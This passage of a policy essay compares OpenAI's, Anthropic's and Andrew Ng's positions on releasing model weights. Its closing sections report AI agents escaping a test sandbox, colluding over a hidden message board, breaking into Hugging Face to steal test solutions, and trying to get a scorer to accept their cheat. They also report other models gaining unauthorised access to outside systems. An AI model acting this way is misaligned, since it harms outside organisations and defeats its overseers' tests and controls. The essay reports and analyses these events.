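That future danger is a reason to withhold a model's weights, but a poor reason to withhold its parameter count, which only a rival developer could use. Sutskever could have repeated his 2016 argument that some rivals might be reckless, but he instead described the rivalry to The Verge as "a maturation of the field".

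Some observers suspected a legal motive too. Developers train language models on web text, much of it copyrighted, so a company that publishes its training data could give evidence to people who want to sue it. Sutskever told Vincent that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

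Critics thought the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model has learned from in order to judge where it will fail, just as they would need to know if a self-driving car had never encountered snow. Sutskever accepted part of this, saying there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, because more people would study them. To allow such study, OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to its systems, but it chose which ones. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for its secrecy but that individual companies should not be making such decisions. She wanted agreed rules and independent scrutiny.

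### The Stanford answer

Six weeks later, at Stanford, Sutskever was more exact about when a model becomes too dangerous to release. In the passage in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he began by arguing that openness prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI. He weighed this against "near-term commercial incentives" and a longer-term danger. He asked the audience to imagine telling an AI to set up a biological research laboratory, and the AI then doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results without further help. He said open-sourcing a model would be "obviously irresponsible" at some level of capability, which he did not specify, but thought it was "a great thing" below that level.

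The interviewer, Ravi Belani, asked whether this reasoning had led OpenAI to close its models, or whether the company had needed money from Microsoft. Sutskever replied that current capability was "still not that high", too low for safety to be the main reason. In the full talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he added that "it goes in phases". He said OpenAI was in the competitive phase, and safety would become the obvious reason later.

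OpenAI's chief scientist was conceding that GPT-4, the company's best model, was not yet dangerous enough to justify keeping it closed for safety reasons. OpenAI had just released it and cited safety among its reasons for secrecy. By his own test, opening GPT-4 would be a great thing. He also granted that critics of closed models had a real concern. He said that the dangers of AI "come into conflict with each other", but he offered no way to limit the power of a company that keeps its models to itself.

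There is reason to believe him about the motive, because his answer did not flatter OpenAI and he had something to lose by giving it. He told the same audience that the founders other than Altman held equity in the company, with capped returns. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reports that he gave that value for his stake in May 2026. OpenAI's own assessments also support his account. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI wrote that its study of GPT-4's usefulness for creating biological threats had found "no significant marginal risk". It acknowledged that open models can lose their safeguards, but said this had "limited consequences" for now because even its most capable models were not especially risky.

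Sutskever's concession about competition does not refute his argument about future models. A company could close a model in 2023 to protect its revenue and still be right that a much stronger model would be too dangerous to release in 2028.

However, the phases are hard to tell apart from outside. A company that already withholds its weights for commercial reasons when its models become dangerous will keep withholding them, and only its explanation will change. To learn whether the safety phase has begun, outsiders have to ask the company, which profits from saying yes. Sutskever acknowledged that people would disagree about where the threshold lies, but he did not propose that anyone outside the company should measure capability or decide when a model had crossed it.

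He was also wrong about how quickly opinion would settle. OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights in July 2026, and its chief executive had begun to change course long before that.

### A partial return

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, startled the American AI companies with a model that rivalled theirs. On 31 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) took its headline from his reply, but the fuller quotation in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) is more guarded. Altman personally thought OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy", but not everyone there agreed with him and it was not the highest priority. He also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

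By April OpenAI was planning an open-weight model. Naveen Rao, then a vice-president at the software company Databricks, gave Fortune (2025) a commercial explanation. The money was moving from the models themselves to the systems that customers build around them, and an open model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. In August 2025, after tests had persuaded it that the marginal risk was small, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. (In between it had released the weights of more specialised models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.)

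OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but later released the weights of a far stronger model, after a competitor had shown that giving weights away could win users. If OpenAI had closed its models because they were becoming more capable, it should have become steadily more closed. The release fits Sutskever's account of a competitive phase fairly well, except that competition now favoured openness.

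A second explanation is that safety also played a part. Once DeepSeek and others had released capable models, criminals could download those, so withholding a similar OpenAI model would protect people less than it would have in 2020. Competition can therefore lower the marginal risk of a release as well as raise its commercial reward. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and the models anyone can download then become more capable without anyone having decided that they should.

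OpenAI kept its strongest models closed throughout. This is consistent with Sutskever's threshold, but also with a commercial strategy of giving away the second-best product and selling the best. More recently, OpenAI has again cited safety as a possible reason for closure. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, OpenAI expects in its new statement of principles that it will at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI takes this to mean that OpenAI may restrict access to its models when safety or security requires it.

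### What the trial left undecided

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and it could have produced a ruling on what OpenAI had promised. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he had invented the name and that "open" stood for "open source". Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that his lawyers showed the jury OpenAI's 2015 founding document, which contains the words "open source technology for the public benefit". The sentence in the document continues "when applicable", so this promise, like the one in the launch announcement, had an exception from the start.

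According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights since 2020, so if Microsoft's money caused the closure, it must have been the money from its first $1 billion investment.

OpenAI's reply is harder to establish because the source, KTVU's *Live updates*, is a reporter's rough running notes from the courtroom, which muddle who said what. According to the notes, the company said in its closing argument that it had publicly amended its founding certificate to remove the open-source aim, so as not to speed up its competitors. If the notes have the gist right, that reason is equally consistent with a business protecting its lead and a laboratory afraid of reckless rivals. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy also asked why Musk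 had launched his own AI company as a for-profit if he believed that AGI belonged in an open-source non-profit.

The jury could decide the case without choosing between these accounts. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), it had to consider whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had violated it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. When Molo said before one session that "we could all die" because of AI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him the jury would not hear such statements, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf's *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (2026). On 18 May the jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would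 appeal.

Sutskever's testimony a week earlier was mostly about Altman. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman told the court he disagreed with that description. The accusation matters for openness because the promise to share the benefits instead of the science depends on the people running the company.

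### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and, with Safe Superintelligence, tried to avoid the competitive phase altogether. The company called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory because it would go directly to superintelligence without selling anything on the way. Its founders wrote that this would insulate their work on safety from short-term commercial pressure. They were responding to a problem Sutskever had described at Stanford, that a company with products to sell considers its rivals when it decides what to keep secret. But the plan was also more closed than anything OpenAI had done, since OpenAI at least let the public use GPT-4.

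Sutskever had become less sure of the plan by 25 November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him. Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever said maybe. He still liked staying out of the market's "rat race", but the work might take longer than expected, and he saw value in letting people see the most powerful AI in use. He said he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people find it hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet, and that reading an essay about one is no substitute for seeing it. He expected companies and governments to take safety more seriously once they had seen such systems. He added that even if the company did go straight to superintelligence, the release would be gradual.

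This is a real change from a plan to show nothing until the end, and it answers part of the complaint that outsiders cannot tell what such a company is doing. But it does not bring Sutskever closer to open weights, because a developer can show people a powerful model through a public service or a demonstration without releasing the weights. With GPT-2, OpenAI did release the weights of each model size in turn.

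Patel had offered aeroplanes and Linux, the open-source operating system, as examples of things that became safer because people used them and found the faults. The two examples support different policies. Aircraft makers learned from accidents without letting everyone copy the aircraft, and a hosted AI model could improve in a similar way. Linux became more reliable partly because any programmer could read the code and repair it, which programmers cannot do with a model on someone else's server. Sutskever's new position allows for learning from use but leaves out most of this outside inspection and repair.

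He did not return to sharing the science either. In the same interview, he said that today's models generalise much worse than people do and that he had ideas about why. When Patel asked what they were, he said that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

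## Why does Anthropic keep Claude's weights closed?

Amodei signed the GPT-2 announcement alongside Sutskever, then left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. He argues for keeping weights closed because AI can at some point become good enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a developer can do nothing about a model with that ability if it is already on other people's computers. This can happen even if AI improves gradually, so his argument doesn't depend on the hard takeoff in Sutskever's 2016 email.

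### The Senate testimony

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee that July, Amodei grouped the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Existing systems could already produce misinformation, and highly autonomous ones might eventually escape human control. He most wanted the senators to consider the risk he expected in between, two to three years away, that people would misuse AI's growing skill in science, especially biology.

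Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying this danger. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or on Google, and the researchers tested whether AI could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, which is sensible for research of this kind but left the public unable to check his claims.

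Anthropic trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests in biology and built systems to catch users who made them. Amodei warned that this would not stop people who built their own AI, stole one, or repurposed a powerful open-source model. He also listed "uncontrolled release" next to "cybertheft" as ways a trained model could be "exported" to the wrong people. On this view, publishing Claude's weights would have much the same result as their theft.

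He was more conciliatory in person. According to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he said that open source is good for most sciences, that small and medium-sized open models are fine, and that even the largest ones released so far carried limited risks. He was not sure he had an objection when the issue was "construed very narrowly", but he objected to where things were going. He told the senators that a developer can monitor and correct a hosted model, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought there might be ways to release a model with guardrails that are harder to remove, and he wanted Congress to challenge the advocates of open models to find them.

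Another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted to make developers liable. He compared them to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to keep too much of it in one place. Nobody would think the label excused the company.

Amodei told the senators to prepare for the biological risk by 2025 or 2026. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that once a model's instructions let an unskilled person do what now takes a doctorate in virology, the number of people capable of a destructive biological attack would rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He thought Anthropic's models might reach that level within the year. In July 2026, three years after the hearing, he was still writing about what sufficiently capable models "may" be able to do. This does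 not prove him wrong, since he had forecast a risk and not an attack, but his timetable has so far been hard to confirm.

### The "red herring"

In July 2025, Amodei called open source "a red herring" on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast, and people repeated the phrase without the question he was answering. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Kantrowitz had asked whether free models might take Anthropic's customers. Amodei replied that when a competitor releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter. He was talking about business and did not retract anything he had told the Senate about safety.

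Amodei did give a reason that bears on safety, though. Programmers can read and repair open-source software such as Linux, but someone who opens a file of weights sees only numbers. On Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, he said that you can look at the weights and still not understand what is going on, and that they lack the "composability" of source code. Anthropic researches interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, but he said this research was not "anywhere close" to making weights readable.

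This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI models to become safer the way Linux did, but a weaker argument for keeping weights closed, because Anthropic's own staff cannot read them either. Researchers who have the weights can at least experiment on a model's inner workings, retrain it to see what changes, and check that it is the same model as last week. When only the developer has the weights, it decides who can do this research.

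Amodei replied that hosted services increasingly offer the same things. Customers can fine-tune some models on the developer's machines, and Anthropic was considering ways to let them examine the activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it handles a request. He wondered how much the weights are worth beyond what such a "thick" service provides. That is a fair question for a business customer, but an outside safety researcher may see more value in the weights, since the company decides what the service shows and can stop offering it.

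He also pointed out that open models are not free to use, because somebody has to pay for the computers that run them. He was talking about prices, but the expense also limits misuse, as Tse and colleagues observed, and this slightly weakens his case.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

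NVIDIA's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared two days later. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Much of the letter is about prices, competition and customers who do not want to depend on one supplier, but it also claims that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". It argues that defenders of computer systems need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks, and that if many teams can examine a model, they will find more of its weaknesses and develop safeguards. It adds that closed models can also be broken into, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that a society that relies on a few of them has "single points of failure".

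The signatories conceded that open weights carry their own risks, but asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories of the NVIDIA letter. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also signed, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

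The many signatures show that the American industry did not want a ban, but they are weak evidence that open models are safer. OpenAI signed within days of warning Washington about powerful open weights. It could do so without contradicting itself because the letter does not say which restrictions would be premature. Most of the signatories also buy, host or build on open models, or sell to people who do. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that NVIDIA benefits from every additional model that needs its chips.

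### Amodei's reply

Amodei wrote in his 27 July answer that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He also agreed with the letter's claims that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

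He thought a ban would address neither of the dangers he had described in January in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The greater danger is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI. That government could keep its model secret, so it hardly matters whether an American company may download Kimi K3. The lesser danger is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the AI itself will have aims its developers did not intend. He wrote that open weights do "potentially" make this worse, but a ban would restrain only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

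Amodei wrote that he had held these positions "consistently for many years". They are old, but his emphasis has changed. His 2023 testimony gave the balance of power between nations one sentence in its account of the risks and gave biology several paragraphs, although its first recommendation was to keep chips and models away from adversaries.

The ranking also implies a reason for keeping Claude closed that the paper does not state. If Anthropic released the weights of its best model, the governments Amodei fears most would have them the same day and would not need to smuggle chips to get them.

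Amodei's first proposal is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. More computing power generally makes a better model, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concludes that China cannot overtake the United States without American ones. At the time, the United States let approved Chinese buyers purchase NVIDIA's H200 chips with a 25% surcharge but blocked the newer Blackwell chips entirely, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. A US official called the quantity so far "trivial", but Amodei wants even that trade to end. However, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models despite the controls, which suggests either that buyers are evading them or that chips matter less than Amodei thinks.

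Amodei's third explanation is distillation, which takes far less computing than training from scratch and so lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba was responsible for "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC report. Amodei wants the government to deter such operations, whether or not the resulting models are open. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, a phrase Amodei endorsed. He could still disagree a good deal with the letter about what is unlawful.

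His third proposal is to require safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought there was nearly a consensus on this, because the Trump administration had moved in that direction and parts of the industry had proposed something similar.

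None of this fully explains why Anthropic keeps all of Claude closed. Amodei's safety argument applies far better to the newest models than to the old ones. By his standard, a model without dangerous capabilities is a public good, and he told the Senate in 2023, in the same month that Claude 2 was released, that the AI systems of the day showed only the "first, nascent signs of risk". Much stronger open models have appeared since, so Claude 2's weights would add little to what a criminal can already download. Anthropic may want to protect its training methods or may think few people would use such an old model, but the paper does not discuss the question.

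### Attackers and defenders

The letter assumes that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could start a pandemic, using widely available materials. Even if only one attack succeeded, defenders would have to protect everyone. He argues that this would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme. Regulators authorised the first covid vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, but manufacturing billions of doses and getting them to people took longer, and an AI model that designs vaccines faster does little to speed that up.

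This is an argument against open weights only if three other things are true: the model tells the attacker something he could not have found out otherwise, he has enough laboratory skill to use it, and a closed model would refuse to tell him. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that refusing is "not straightforward", since anyone can claim to be taking a virology class at Stanford. But the developer of a closed model can still try to make it refuse, and can tighten the refusals when they fail.

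Computer security may be different, because a company that finds a flaw in its software can send a repair to millions of machines within days, and nobody can do that with human immune systems. The signatories could also cite an attack from earlier that month, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a commercial model, the model's guardrails blocked the request, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The Next Web reports that the company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

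A closed developer's models had carried out the attack, and safeguards meant to stop criminals had delayed the victim. This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will do security work when they ask, but it is less clear that everyone else needs one. A developer could have approved Hugging Face for trusted access in advance, but protecting future victims this way would require predicting who they will be or approving a great many organisations.

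The letter's argument is based mostly on cybersecurity and Amodei's on biology, and each could be right about its own field. But a developer that releases a general model releases its capabilities in both fields. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as one promising way to make open models safer.

He wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle the matter, but it can settle only part of it. Examiners could compare how far volunteers get in planning an attack with and without the model's help. Tests of the model cannot show how quickly factories will make vaccines, or whether a small hospital will ever install the defensive software that an open model makes possible. Whether an open model helps defenders more than attackers also depends on those things, and people will disagree about them however good the tests are.

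### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration and formerly its AI czar, says Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture. He thinks it uses fear of AI to get rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them, which would remove start-ups and open models as competitors. NVIDIA made a similar accusation in 2025, when its spokesperson said that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

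*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how the dispute resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei, according to people Baker trusted, had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks added that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for their licences, because models would have to wait for approval while China's went ahead. He thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

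Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because it takes so much computing to train and run. He thought open models would only partly correct this, since they also need that computing, but he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models". This repeated the July position in a friendlier tone. Anthropic has not changed the July paper, except for a correction the next day to credit AE Studio.

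Anthropic does stand to gain. Kahn put its annualized revenue at $65 billion, nearly all of which presumably depends on customers paying for models they cannot download, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A free model that is almost as good would push its prices down. In *Anthropic's position on open weights models*, the commentator dsebastien (2026) observes that Anthropic's denial is "technically true while every specific ask narrows the space open models can operate in". The exemptions do not resolve this criticism, because they protect small developers, who are little threat to Anthropic, while the tests would apply to companies like Moonshot, which do threaten its business.

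But Amodei opposed the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. He also called for mandatory tests in July 2023, when Anthropic had only just begun to earn money. He told Cheeky Pint that the company had no revenue at the start of that year. That makes it less likely that he invented the danger to protect Anthropic's sales, though he could already have had future sales in mind.

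Amodei's self-interest doesn't make him wrong about viruses, though his rules could still close the market even if he is sincere. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, so if a motive were enough to refute an argument, the letter's argument would fail too. The accusation of self-interest matters more in deciding who writes the tests. In 2023 Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, should oversee them. But if the agency relied on Anthropic's experts to judge what is dangerous, it could still adopt Anthropic's standard for passing, even if everyone involved were honest.

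Kahn is not persuaded by the comparison with the DMV. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though big chains find the rules easier to follow. This answers the claim that regulation must end in monopoly. But opening a restaurant does not cost billions of dollars, and an industry with only a handful of frontier developers can lose fewer of them before it becomes a monopoly.

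### Would a mandatory test be a ban?

In 2023 Amodei said that Congress should require models to "pass according to certain standards before deployment". The 2026 paper says only that they should "go through" testing, and does not say what happens to an open-weight model that fails. If failure has no consequences, the test only informs people, but if failure blocks release, the choice of what to test matters a great deal.

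Examiners would have to test open and closed models differently for the tests to be fair. A closed model reaches the public with its filters and monitoring in place, so examiners can reasonably test it that way. Some people will use an open model with its refusals removed, so examiners would have to test it without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The same weights could then pass if offered as a hosted service but fail if released for download. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards, no open version could pass until somebody invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

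Such a test would therefore effectively ban open release of the most capable models. Amodei could still truthfully say that he does not want to ban open weights "as a category", because weaker models would remain legal. But as AI improves, the test would stop developers from openly releasing more and more models, including the ones that compete with Claude.

That may still be the right policy. Amodei often compares AI models to aeroplanes, and people accept safety rules that ban unsafe aeroplanes. The July letter's alternative is to wait for "demonstrated harms". This works well for products that can be recalled, but badly for open weights, because developers cannot recall them. In its analysis of Amodei's proposals, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also favours regulating capability and risk instead of openness alone, but adds that institutions must adapt to the wide availability of powerful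 AI.

Amodei's own doubts about testing make the rule stricter for open models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it. He told the Senate that tests would at least once pass a model that turned out to be unsafe, and that the government would then need a way to recall or modify it. This is possible with a hosted model but not with an open one, so an open model would need a larger margin of safety at release. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that any extra risk from open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", because everyone knows before any test that an open model cannot be recalled.

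The rule would also have to work on models from China. American officials can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking anyone, which is one advantage of openness. But if the model fails, they cannot make a Chinese developer such as Moonshot take it down. They could forbid American companies to use it, but Amodei says such a ban would do nothing about misuse. If they don't act, the rule holds back American open models while Chinese ones circulate freely.

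Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Early in 2025 he supported talks with China but was "not especially optimistic" about them. By July 2026 he thought limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons might be possible, since such weapons would threaten China too. According to Willison, the day after Amodei's paper came out, Amodei and Sutskever were among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development.

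## Why does Andrew Ng think open models are safer?

Andrew Ng doubts that models are the right thing to regulate, so he disagrees with Amodei before the question of how to test them comes up. He sees models as tools and wants the law to govern how people use them. He also thinks openness makes AI safer, because more people can find a model's faults and defenders can run it without asking permission. And he thinks much of the talk about danger comes from companies that would rather not compete with free models. One can accept some of these claims without the others, and Ng has better evidence for the claim about defenders than for the rest.

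### The accusation of 2023

Ng knows the large companies from working at them. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and later became chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. He also taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were creating fear of human extinction. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he called this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage open source. Business Insider reports that he thought the companies hoped to trigger strict regulation. Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says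 big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023) summarises him as agreeing that governments should regulate AI but objecting to the direction they were taking.

His position has hardly changed since. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the extinction warnings were science fiction. He repeated this in September 2026 and also called the warnings a PR wave meant to shape regulation, as Constantin reports. In August, The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarised an interview in which he blamed a "handful" of large laboratories.

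Like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, this explains why a company might exaggerate a danger but does not show that it has. In July 2026 Ng went further and wrote that "a meaningful fraction of work on AI safety" now aims at stoking fears, but did not say which work or how large a fraction.

### Regulating applications instead of technology

That remark comes from *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter to readers of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. In the same letter, Ng wrote that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe, and that whether it helps or harms depends more on responsible use than on how it was made. He would therefore put less effort into making language models "safe" and more into making sure that people use them responsibly. He had objected on similar grounds to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest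 models.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses, a bank uses the same model to decide who gets a loan, and a fraudster uses it to write convincing emails. A law about applications would require the hospital to prove that its tool works, forbid the bank from discriminating, and punish the fraudster, but it would put no duties on the company that made the model. A law about technology would put duties on that company before anyone had decided how to use the model, as Amodei's pre-release tests would.

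Ng's case for regulating applications rather than models is strong for ordinary harms. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every use, and a model that is harmless in a classroom may be dangerous in a clinic. Rules on the model also burden everyone who wants it for routine work. But a law about applications only works if someone can be held responsible for the use. A hospital can be found and can lose its licence. A person who wants to start an epidemic will not apply for approval, and mass murder is already illegal, so the law can do little except punish that person afterwards.

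Rules about the technology itself, however, burden open models much more than closed ones. On 23 July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A company can do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but not with copies that other people run from published weights, so such a rule could stop companies from publishing weights at all.

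Ng does not oppose every rule aimed at developers. In a 2026 letter in the newsletter The Batch, he discussed a White House executive order with guidance for companies that build frontier models. He repeated his worry about overregulation but credited the order with promoting AI while taking security into account.

### Sunlight

Ng wrote in July that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". At a conference in Berkeley on 1 August, he again said open models are safer, citing cybersecurity and transparency, according to 張 in *AI專家吳恩達指開源模型比閉源更安全 談同事為何用中國模型*.

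The July letter gives no example of anyone finding a fault in a model because its weights were open. It needs one, because nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads code, which was Amodei's point about Linux. Some supporters of openness also want more than weights. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls for "truly open source" models instead.

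Ng's argument works better for the software around a model. In July he and a colleague released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that can write a document, send a message or change a calendar entry. An agent needs a harness, the program that lets a model act on a computer's files and applications. OpenWorker's harness is ordinary code, so any programmer can look for security flaws in it and propose fixes.

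### The attack on Hugging Face

Ng's July letter relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI system that had taken many thousands of actions, and said the company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test.

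OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws, to measure how well its models could attack software. To find the most the models could do, it reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public service. OpenAI meant to isolate the models from the internet except through a program that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, broke in, and reached the database that contained them.

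METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their finding that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

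Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They spent the following days trying to make sure the scorer would accept it. OpenAI later found that its scorer did not check for what the agents were worried about, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

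The damage was small for an intrusion that got so far. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests, and they did not alter any public models.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alarms, had detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the security team sent its logs to commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face put it. The blocked requests went to Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the news report in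 Ng's newsletter, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the passwords in the logs left the company's systems. Ng concluded that an open model had helped the defence after closed models had caused the attack and then hindered the response.

### What the later reports change

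Ng warned his readers that details were still emerging, and his account of the events has held up better than the conclusion he drew from them. He used the incident to challenge the closed companies' claim that their strong guardrails keep people safe. But no customer was using the attacking models, and their guardrails were largely off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how well a public service's guardrails work. A model without its refusals is closer to what anyone can make from open weights, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

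The incident is much better evidence that a closed laboratory can have a dangerous accident. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Withholding a model's weights from the public does nothing to prevent accidents by the developer's own staff.

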